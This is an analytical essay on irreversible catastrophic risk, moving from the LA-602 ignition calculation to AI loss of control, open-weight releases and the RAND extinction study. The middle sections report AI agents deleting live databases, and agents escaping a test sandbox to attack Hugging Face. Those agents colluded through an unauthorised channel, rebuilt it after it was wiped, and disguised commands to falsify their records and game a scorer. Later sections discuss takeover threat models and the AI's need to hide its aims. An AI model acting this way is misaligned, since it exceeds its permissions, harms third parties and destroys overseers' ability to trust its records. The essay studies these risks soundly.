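The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a lower estimate in the report would barely reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Using 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion would lower the total by only a tenth of one per cent.

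We can apply the formula to the atmosphere by setting P(X|A) to zero, as Bethe would have wanted. If the argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, meeting Compton's limit would require the chance of ignition, given a flaw, to be below 0.3%. That seems plausible, because most flaws would not have changed the conclusion. For example, if the cross section had been twice the assumed value, the margin of 1.6 would have vanished, but the bomb would still have been far too small to heat the air enough to ignite it.

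To indicate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments in physics may fail less often, but a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, also had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this effect and still found the risk to be tiny.

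If a calculation puts a risk at 10%, an unknown flaw in it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But a risk estimated at one in a billion can hardly be any lower, so doubt pushes the estimate up. This is not a reason to avoid every action that somebody can imagine ending in disaster. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems no safer.

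The best remedy for a possible flaw in one argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. The case against ignition included two partly independent arguments. LA-602 compared energy gains and losses, while Bethe argued that stars contain the same elements and would have burned them quickly if they reacted easily. But both arguments used the same nuclear theory, and Bethe conceded that astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were themselves theoretical.

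The same community made a serious error eight years later. On March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers at Los Alamos had treated lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as nearly inert, but fast neutrons broke it apart and produced tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fed the explosion. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory but left out an important reaction.

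Bravo's yield was about two to four times what its designers had predicted. An error of that size in LA-602 would have more than cancelled the safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the 100-million-fold shortfall in the energy needed. The two calculations also had different aims, since the Bravo designers were trying to predict a yield while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to find the worst case. Still, worst-case numbers for the known reactions can't protect against a missing reaction, and LA-602 acknowledged this when it mentioned other modes of burning.

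### A Compton constant for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, define a similar number for AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that a superintelligence will escape human control. They call the Compton story apocryphal and put Compton's figure at 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's. They argue that a good estimate for AI would matter to policy, and that experts now disagree about whether the probability is negligible or so high that losing control is the default outcome.

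Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks developers should have to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. Russell compares this with nuclear power, where he says people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown. Some AI executives put the risk of extinction closer to one in ten.

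Engels and colleagues also point out that one number would not be enough if the danger recurs. Suppose that people must keep control of a new system at regular intervals of length τ, that each attempt fails with probability p, and that any failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 1% and there is one attempt a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to half after about 69 years. With one attempt a month, it takes less than six years. The formula treats p as constant, but p could rise if later systems are harder to control, or fall if people get better at controlling them. Bethe dealt with this problem for bombs by asking for a new calculation before each new design.

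The physicists could make a fresh calculation because they had a theory of how ignition would happen. They could list the nuclei in air, work out how much energy each reaction would release, and measure or bound how often it would occur. When they didn't know a number, they could usually tell whether a higher or lower value was more dangerous and choose one at that end. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people would lose control of a superintelligence. Researchers don't know which quantities to compare, let alone the worst value each could take. The framework of Engels and colleagues also has to allow for a system that is trying to defeat its overseers, a difficulty the physicists did not face. Engels and colleagues based their own estimates on simplified games and do not present them as a measurement of the real risk.

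Suppose a company calculates that its system has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the calculation rests on a poor model, and that if it does, the chance of losing control is 5%. The overall risk, by the formula of Ord and colleagues, is then about 1%, ten thousand times the company's figure. The 20% and 5% are invented, but nobody can yet justify much smaller numbers, and a company that needs a low estimate to release a product has an obvious reason to find one. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team make the estimate while a second looks for flaws in it.

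This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring risk estimate, but a weaker objection to asking for one. Under Russell's rule, a developer that could not calculate the risk could not deploy the system, so the lack of a theory would count against release. Critics could reply that such a rule would have stopped many useful inventions. Engineers built steam engines for a century before anyone had a theory of them, and they learned a good deal from boilers that burst. But that learning was possible only because other engineers survived to build better boilers.

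## Deleted data, released models and permanent loss of control

Like the boiler-makers, software engineers learn from breakdowns, but they can also keep a perfect copy of whatever might break. In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, seemed to have lost its copies when an AI coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, this wiped out months of customer data and caused a 30-hour outage.

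The backups disappeared because they sat on the same storage volume as the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed this arrangement more than the model. His cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data a few days later, apparently in full. Railway also broadened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours before permanently erasing it.

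The investor Jason Lemkin reported a similar experience in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to the agent's messages, nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

In both cases the first report of a permanent loss was wrong. The owners got their data back because a copy survived somewhere the agent had not reached. Without one, Crane would have had to piece the records together from emails and receipts. A 48-hour delay before deletion preserves quasi-option value, since storage costs little and two days are usually enough for an owner to notice a mistake.

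### Published weights

Deleted data can be recovered because it is easy to copy, but easy copying also makes it practically impossible to withdraw a published model. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, people use the model through a website or an app, and the developer can correct it, restrict it or switch it off for everyone at once. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough storage can download them and run the model without contacting the developer again.

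Model weights are hard to recall once they have been released. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people kept sharing them. A recall has to reach every copy, because any copy that remains can be duplicated. If a thousand people hold the weights and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting them on request, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

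Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further and remove the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists both problems. It adds that people can run open-weight models where nobody monitors their use.

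After a model is released, people can still limit the harm. Websites can stop hosting the files, which deters casual users. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which is most effective against the largest models because they need expensive hardware. The developer can keep its next version private. But if the released model can help someone make a weapon today, it will still be able to in ten years. The more durable remedy is to protect whatever the model threatens. Software companies can fix the flaws it can find, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers.

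The harm from a released model can be reversible even if the model cannot be recalled. For example, if a model finds a flaw in a program, a patch makes the program secure again even though the model is still in circulation. Publishing weights is most dangerous where no such defence exists or would take years to build.

As in the invented valley, the case for waiting is that a developer can publish its model's weights next year but cannot take them back once published. In the meantime, though, researchers and defenders go without a model they could run without anyone's permission. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, needed such a model in July 2026.

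### The Hugging Face break-in

That month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computers, and had turned off safeguards that normally restrained them. The agents were supposed to work in a closed environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to gain an advantage in the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had never meant to release.

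In August, the research organisation METR published an independent investigation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had first reported that the models were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that most of the attacking agents were looking for information about the scoring, which would help them cheat.

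This was a serious loss of control as the EU code defines it, because for several days OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. The damage was small for the number of attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software it distributes was clean. It later reported that the agents had taken no user data, according to SANS Institute's *SEC536*.

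Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion, and staff had started to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. They closed the way in and revoked and replaced the exposed credentials. They also rebuilt roughly a third of their infrastructure from clean copies because, as the SANS Institute explains, they could not tell scattered test code from real malicious software.

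To find out what the agents had done, the staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, and so blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. It could do so because it had never published the weights. If other people had been running copies on their own servers, switching off OpenAI's copy would not have stopped them.

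Hugging Face could recover because it had good records and clean copies, and its staff still controlled the machines. Some of the loss was irreversible in a narrow sense, since nobody can make an exposed password secret again. But once a new password replaces the old one, the old one's secrecy no longer matters.

OpenAI's own first repair was less successful. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, recounts that agents had been getting round their restrictions since May. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security investigation that inadvertently wiped the agents' message channel, which the investigators did not know existed. By July 8 the agents had set up another.

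METR, working with the research group Redwood Research, also found that some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained a command disguised as another. These seem to have been small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer. But people who want to undo an attack rely on the same records, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better disguises.

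OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep objected to describing it as an AI gone rogue. He pointed out that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs appeared. That is partly encouraging, because OpenAI can make all of those decisions differently in future.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more strictly than the EU code does, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path for people to regain it. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI's agents came close to meeting the first half of the definition. They did not meet the second half, because both companies had clear ways to stop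 them. The incident is therefore consistent with the report's judgement, but the agents got further than many readers would have expected in February.

### When nobody can correct the mistake

A superintelligence able to defeat every attempt to correct it would make such repairs impossible. This is a central point of *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s. He expects that researchers could give such a system safe aims if they had as many attempts as scientists usually get. But he worries that they must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong, because if they fail, nobody will be alive to try again.

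Loss of control could be permanent even if nobody died. It would be enough for a misaligned system to have a reason to keep its aims and the ability to stop people from changing them. The mistake in its aims would then lead the system to block their correction, an obstacle engineers don't face when they study a collapsed bridge.

More testing is of limited help, because researchers can safely test only systems too weak to take over, and must then trust that the results apply to one that is strong enough. Suppose that a control method has worked on 1,000 weaker systems without a failure. If the next system were of the same kind, a standard statistical rule would put the chance of failure below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the next system differs in the most important way, since it is the first that could get away with misbehaving, and researchers cannot tell from the 1,000 successes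 how much that changes the risk.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry through a longer argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The paper, published in *Science*, has 25 authors, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They first explain how a well-meaning developer could give a system the wrong goals. The rewards used in training capture only part of what people want, and the training data leave out many situations the system will later encounter.

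A capable system with such goals could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence officials and form coalitions with humans or other AI systems. It might also copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do. Its developer would then have much the same problem as a company trying to take back weights it had published. Bengio and colleagues add that competition might push people to hand over control even if the system does not plot to take it. Companies and armies that pay humans to check every AI decision could lose to rivals that do not.

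"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" warns that people "may irreversibly lose control" of autonomous systems, and that unchecked progress could end in "a large-scale loss of life and the biosphere", along with the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. This is the paper's only mention of the biosphere, and it does not explain how the biosphere would be lost. The phrase is also ambiguous, because if "large-scale" applies to the biosphere too, it means enormous damage to living nature, far short of the death of every organism. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that AI could sterilise the Earth, though it is good evidence that prominent researchers take a permanent loss of control seriously.

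They fear that repair may come too late, so they want large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also want governments to adopt rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Such rules would save lawmakers from deciding in the middle of a crisis, and would impose little burden if the crisis never came.

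### Practice, partial failures and other defenders

Critics of the first-failure argument doubt that people would face the critical attempt without earlier practice. Weaker systems also misbehave, and engineers have time to study them. After July 2026, researchers had tens of thousands of messages showing how agents adopt one another's goals and get round restrictions, and no one had died in the process. If dangerous behaviour usually appears before dangerous ability, people may get many chances to learn before they face a system they cannot stop.

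Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear at safe levels of ability. A weak system with bad aims gains nothing by attempting a takeover that would fail, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could succeed. He also expects abilities to grow quickly enough to break several safety methods at once.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports each side. The agents broke rules long before they could have taken over anything important, as the critics would predict. But the trouble began in May and OpenAI's staff still had not understood it in early July, and a warning is useful only if somebody recognises it in time. The next warning may also be harder to recognise if agents put as much effort into deceiving human investigators as these put into deceiving a scoring program.

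The argument also seems to assume a sharp line between systems that people can correct and those they cannot, but people can lose control by degrees. An AI system might control a company's servers but not the power supply, or outwit one team of engineers but not a government. In such cases, people can use the control they still have to regain what they lost.

The ability to recover from a loss of control can greatly reduce the long-term risk. With a 1% risk of failure each year, the formula of Engels and colleagues gave even odds of keeping control for 69 years, but it treats every failure as permanent. If people recovered from nine failures out of ten, there would be even odds of avoiding a permanent loss of control for about 690 years. This assumes that recovery stays equally likely throughout. If recovery gets harder as systems become more capable, as seems probable, the period would be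 shorter.

Other organisations can also step in when one developer fails. Hugging Face stopped agents whose developer had not understood what they were doing. Similarly, governments, rival companies and well-behaved AI systems might contain a superintelligence that escaped from a single laboratory. They would have the best chance with AI systems that were about as capable as the escaped one and did not share its faults.

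Yudkowsky doubts that such a balance would protect people for long, because very capable AI systems might make agreements with one another that left humans out. OpenAI's agents were far less capable than that, but more than a thousand of them cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But they all came from one company, and systems from rival developers may have less in common.

Together, these replies suggest that the first failure of any kind is unlikely to be one that nobody can correct. They are weaker against the claim that such a failure will happen eventually. If developers keep building more capable systems and no control method works perfectly, practice on small failures may only delay it. Whether practice does more than that depends on whether control methods improve faster than the systems they have to control.

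### Harms that add up

Losing control gradually is not always safer than losing it suddenly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful AI causes suddenly, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society over many years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event leads people to treat everyday harms from AI, such as fraud and surveillance, as separate from existential risk.

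When one station in a power grid breaks down, its load shifts to neighbouring stations, which fail too if they are already near their limits. Kasirzadeh describes failures spreading in a similar way through economies, governments and armed forces, which all depend on one another. A mistake by one AI system can grow as other systems build on its output, and a network that has absorbed many small disturbances may suddenly fail to absorb the next.

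Kasirzadeh's main illustration is an imagined world in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to settle facts in public. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People who assume someone is always watching have stopped speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A government could perhaps deal with any one of these problems, but an epidemic would be harder to manage if half the country thought reports of it were fake.

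A toy calculation shows how people might overlook the decline. Suppose a society's capacity to cope starts at 100, and the society collapses if that figure drops below 50. Each year a shock takes away 10 points and people then win back 8, so every year looks like a setback followed by a good recovery. In the first year, the shock lowers the figure to 90. In the 22nd year, a shock of the same size lowers it from 58 to 48, and the society collapses.

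It is harder to see why such a collapse would be permanent. It would probably destroy much of the technology that caused it, and survivors without electricity would not be under automated surveillance. Societies have rebuilt after plagues and wars. Kasirzadeh explains in some detail how harms could build up, but the imagined world of 2040 does not by itself show that nobody could rebuild afterwards.

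A gradual loss of control could more easily become permanent if nothing collapsed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people and institutions handing one decision after another to AI systems because they decide faster or better. Each transfer may be sensible. But officials who no longer make decisions gradually lose the ability to judge them, and the institutions through which people could object may wither. People could be numerous, healthy and rich, and still have no practical way to change course.

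Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of control as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. Delegation alone does not prove this, since people often take tasks back when they are dissatisfied. A government could test whether it can still replace or do without an important AI system by occasionally switching to another one or running without it for a week.

### The chance that recovery fails

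Sienicki and Sienicki also offer a simple way to keep the size of a disaster apart from its permanence. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The total probability of reaching any of them is

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E means that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs. Q is the probability of avoiding all three after the catastrophe, so 1 − Q is the probability that recovery fails. The last term covers permanent outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, for example when people gradually hand over control.

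The formula only combines probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 10%, recovery fails in one case out of 20, and there is a further 1% chance of a permanent loss of influence without a catastrophe.

| Case | Catastrophe | Recovery fails | Permanent loss after a catastrophe | Permanent loss without one | Total |
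|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Half as many catastrophes | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Better recovery | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |

With these numbers, better recovery reduces the total risk more than halving the chance of a catastrophe does. Food stores, offline copies of essential knowledge, or power stations that engineers can run by hand might improve recovery. But neither improvement affects the gradual route, which makes up two-thirds of the risk at the start, so a government that prepared only for catastrophes would leave most of the risk in place.

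Estimating Q takes care because people have to avoid all three outcomes. Suppose that after a catastrophe they had a 90% chance of avoiding each one. Multiplying the three chances gives about 73%, but that is correct only if the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 90%, and if no two ever occurred together, it would be 70%.

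Q can also fall when people become safer. In the starting case, the 10% chance of a catastrophe consists of a 9.5% chance of one from which people would recover and a 0.5% chance of one from which they would not. Suppose a new safety rule prevents most of the milder disasters and a few of the worst, reducing these chances to 1.6% and 0.4%. Recovery now fails after one catastrophe in five instead of one in 20, but the chance of any catastrophe has dropped from 10% to 2%, and the chance of one that causes permanent loss has dropped from 0.5% to 0.4%.

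The hardest part is showing that a loss is permanent. A society that has not recovered after 50 years may still recover after 200, so a long delay is weak evidence that the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who predicts a permanent loss to explain what would prevent recovery. One explanation is extinction, though it requires a separate argument that AI could physically kill everyone. Another is a superintelligence that keeps blocking every attempt to regain control. A ruined economy is not enough, because the survivors could start to rebuild it.

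Like the definitions of existential catastrophe, all three outcomes concern people. To include other life, one would have to add outcomes such as the collapse of complex life and estimate the chance of recovery from each separately, because something that prevents people from regaining power might not prevent a forest from growing back.

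## The RAND study: could AI kill every human?

Showing that AI could cause human extinction requires explaining how it would reach and kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this is difficult because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. They add that a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, though it may be doomed.

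Three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, looked for such an explanation in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. RAND is an American institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Vermeer, who says pandemics and nuclear war feel like more real dangers to him than AI doom, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team studied whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They considered only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of society.

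The RAND researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining three familiar threats (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and working out what an AI would have to do in each case and what would stand in its way. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one among these three could not prove it, because the team might not have thought of every possible scenario.

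### Bombs, disease and heat

The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer thinks some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Fires in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. If the team is right, Torres's imaginary machine that fires every nuclear weapon to bring about world peace would fail, because the survivors could still fight each other.

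Disease is harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. But a disease kills only those who catch it, and some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. If 1% of people avoided infection, more than 80 million would survive, however deadly the disease was. The AI would have to find and kill them in some other way. The researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, and they could not rule it out.

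Ordinary global warming would not kill every human, even if AI made it faster, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis. It is the clearest threat they found, and human industry could in principle carry it out, but they add that it is unclear how AI would help. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors.

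Assessing each route separately may understate the danger. The researchers acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and might die out long after the attack.

### Four things an AI would need

From these scenarios the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

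1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The chance of an AI having all four could be much higher than multiplying their separate chances would give. If each had an even chance, the result would be about 6%, but that assumes the four are independent. They are unlikely to be, since a system capable of running a power grid by itself would probably also be good at deceiving people. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

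The need for an objective is the most disputed item. According to Vermeer, none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five groups. In four, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing. In the fifth, nobody intends it; for example, profitable solar panels could crowd out the world's crops. The two positions are compatible because Vermeer's claim covers only the routes his team examined.

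An AI might also kill people as a means to another end, such as preventing them from switching it off. That motive would explain killing most people better than killing everyone. A few thousand survivors on remote islands would be no threat to the AI, and hunting them down would take time and resources. Killing them too would require either an AI that aims to kill everyone or a change to the planet that kills people wherever they are.

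Vermeer concludes that nobody should halt AI development on these grounds. He thinks shutting it down makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI. That is too strong, because a planner can care a great deal about the benefits and still prefer to wait if waiting reduces the risk enough. His other recommendations are easier to accept: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better disease surveillance, and more research on AI safety. Most of these would also help against human attackers.

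### An AI already in control

About a month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to make the public aware of such dangers, called its main conclusion vastly overconfident. The group objected that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

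Its main objection is that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might take control of the world with a similar show of strength, or by persuasion. It could then cause extinction by any means it liked, and might have billions of years to do so.

This reply removes several of the obstacles the RAND team relied on. An AI that already ruled would not need to hide, and it would control the factories. It could spend decades building machines to replace the people who maintained it. Isolated communities might survive a pandemic for a few years, but they could hardly hold out for centuries against an AI in power. It might not have to kill anyone if it could prevent births.

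But the reply gives no reason why an AI would kill everyone. An AI that ruled for billions of years might never choose to, and the probability that it would needs a separate estimate. The reply is also not evidence that an AI could take over. Human soldiers conquered the Netherlands, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. To prevent a similar liberation, an AI would have to defeat every government.

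The RAND findings are therefore a fairly good answer to whether an AI could kill everyone while governments could still resist it. They provide very little evidence about an AI that has already taken over, so they give people who think a takeover is likely no reason to be reassured.

### Could an AI survive without people?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also bases an argument on the fourth item on the RAND list. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that losing to a superintelligence could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that if this happened in a world like today's, the AI would probably doom itself as well.

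AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. The specialised processors in data centres last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

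A superintelligence might work all this out for itself, but unless it had tested its ability to replace every part of the chain, its future would depend on skills it had never used. AI Impacts argues that such tests would be hard to conceal, because people would notice an AI running its own chip plant much sooner than they would notice it lying about its aims. Robots as dexterous as humans would help, but they would still have to learn the work, as people do. An AI could instead persuade or force the existing experts to serve it, though it would need the cooperation of many people in several countries.

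The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts admits that an AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, but adds that it would also have less reason to seize power. Some humans commit murder and then suicide, so an AI that didn't care about its own survival might still kill people.

AI Impacts treats this dependence as a reason for a sensible AI not to attack, but the RAND team treats it as a physical limit, which would also stop an AI that had miscalculated or did not care. In the team's pandemic scenario, once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, includes a similar argument that if superintelligence comes before AI can sustain itself, a collapse of civilisation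 would destroy the AI while some humans lived on.

That limit protects people less against some threats than others. For the climate scenario, The Sociable lists only three minimum requirements from the RAND report, and the AI's ability to survive without people is not among them. Long-lived gases would keep heating the planet even after all computers had failed.

Advances in automation have weakened the AI Impacts argument without overturning it. Running a supply chain takes a lot of planning and engineering, and AI systems have become much better at both, but robots have lagged behind. Factories use millions of robots, but most repeat set movements in places that people have arranged for them, and technicians repair them. No country can yet run its power grid or make advanced chips without human workers.

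The share of essential jobs that still need people is a poor measure of this protection. If robots could do 999 of 1,000 essential jobs, an AI would still depend on humans for the last one, but that dependence would end once robots learned that job, perhaps with little warning. An AI could also make its existing equipment last longer. If it had enough processors for six years of full use, running a sixth of them at a time would make them last 36 years, provided the stored ones did not decay. That might be long enough to learn how to make more.

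Ordinary business could weaken the safeguard that AI Impacts relies on most, which is AI's dependence on human industry. People would be suspicious of an AI that secretly practised making chips. But if companies automate their own chip plants to save money, AI systems will get that practice openly, and nobody will have a particular reason to be alarmed. The dependence is good evidence against a sudden extermination today, but it would be much weaker evidence if companies had spent 20 years trying to remove it.

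### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who spoke carefully in public expressed fear in private.

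Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems' aims match what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. He said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

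The three men made different claims. Coxon described what his colleagues believe and gave no probability in that statement. Hubinger gave a probability that every human would die, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that it is a personal estimate. Marks included outcomes that people might survive. None of them was talking about models already in use, and Hubinger considers the risk from those low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

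Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk, and that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

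Some critics accused the companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are to raise their value and attract favourable regulation. That doesn't explain well why Coxon left, by his own account, two months before he would have received his shares, or why Hubinger announced that his employer doesn't know how to solve the central problem. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, though they concede that such vague warnings can't be checked.

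The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a better objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, but doubts that those people know much about war or the world outside their field. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human. He says he has never seen anyone who gives such warnings explain this convincingly.

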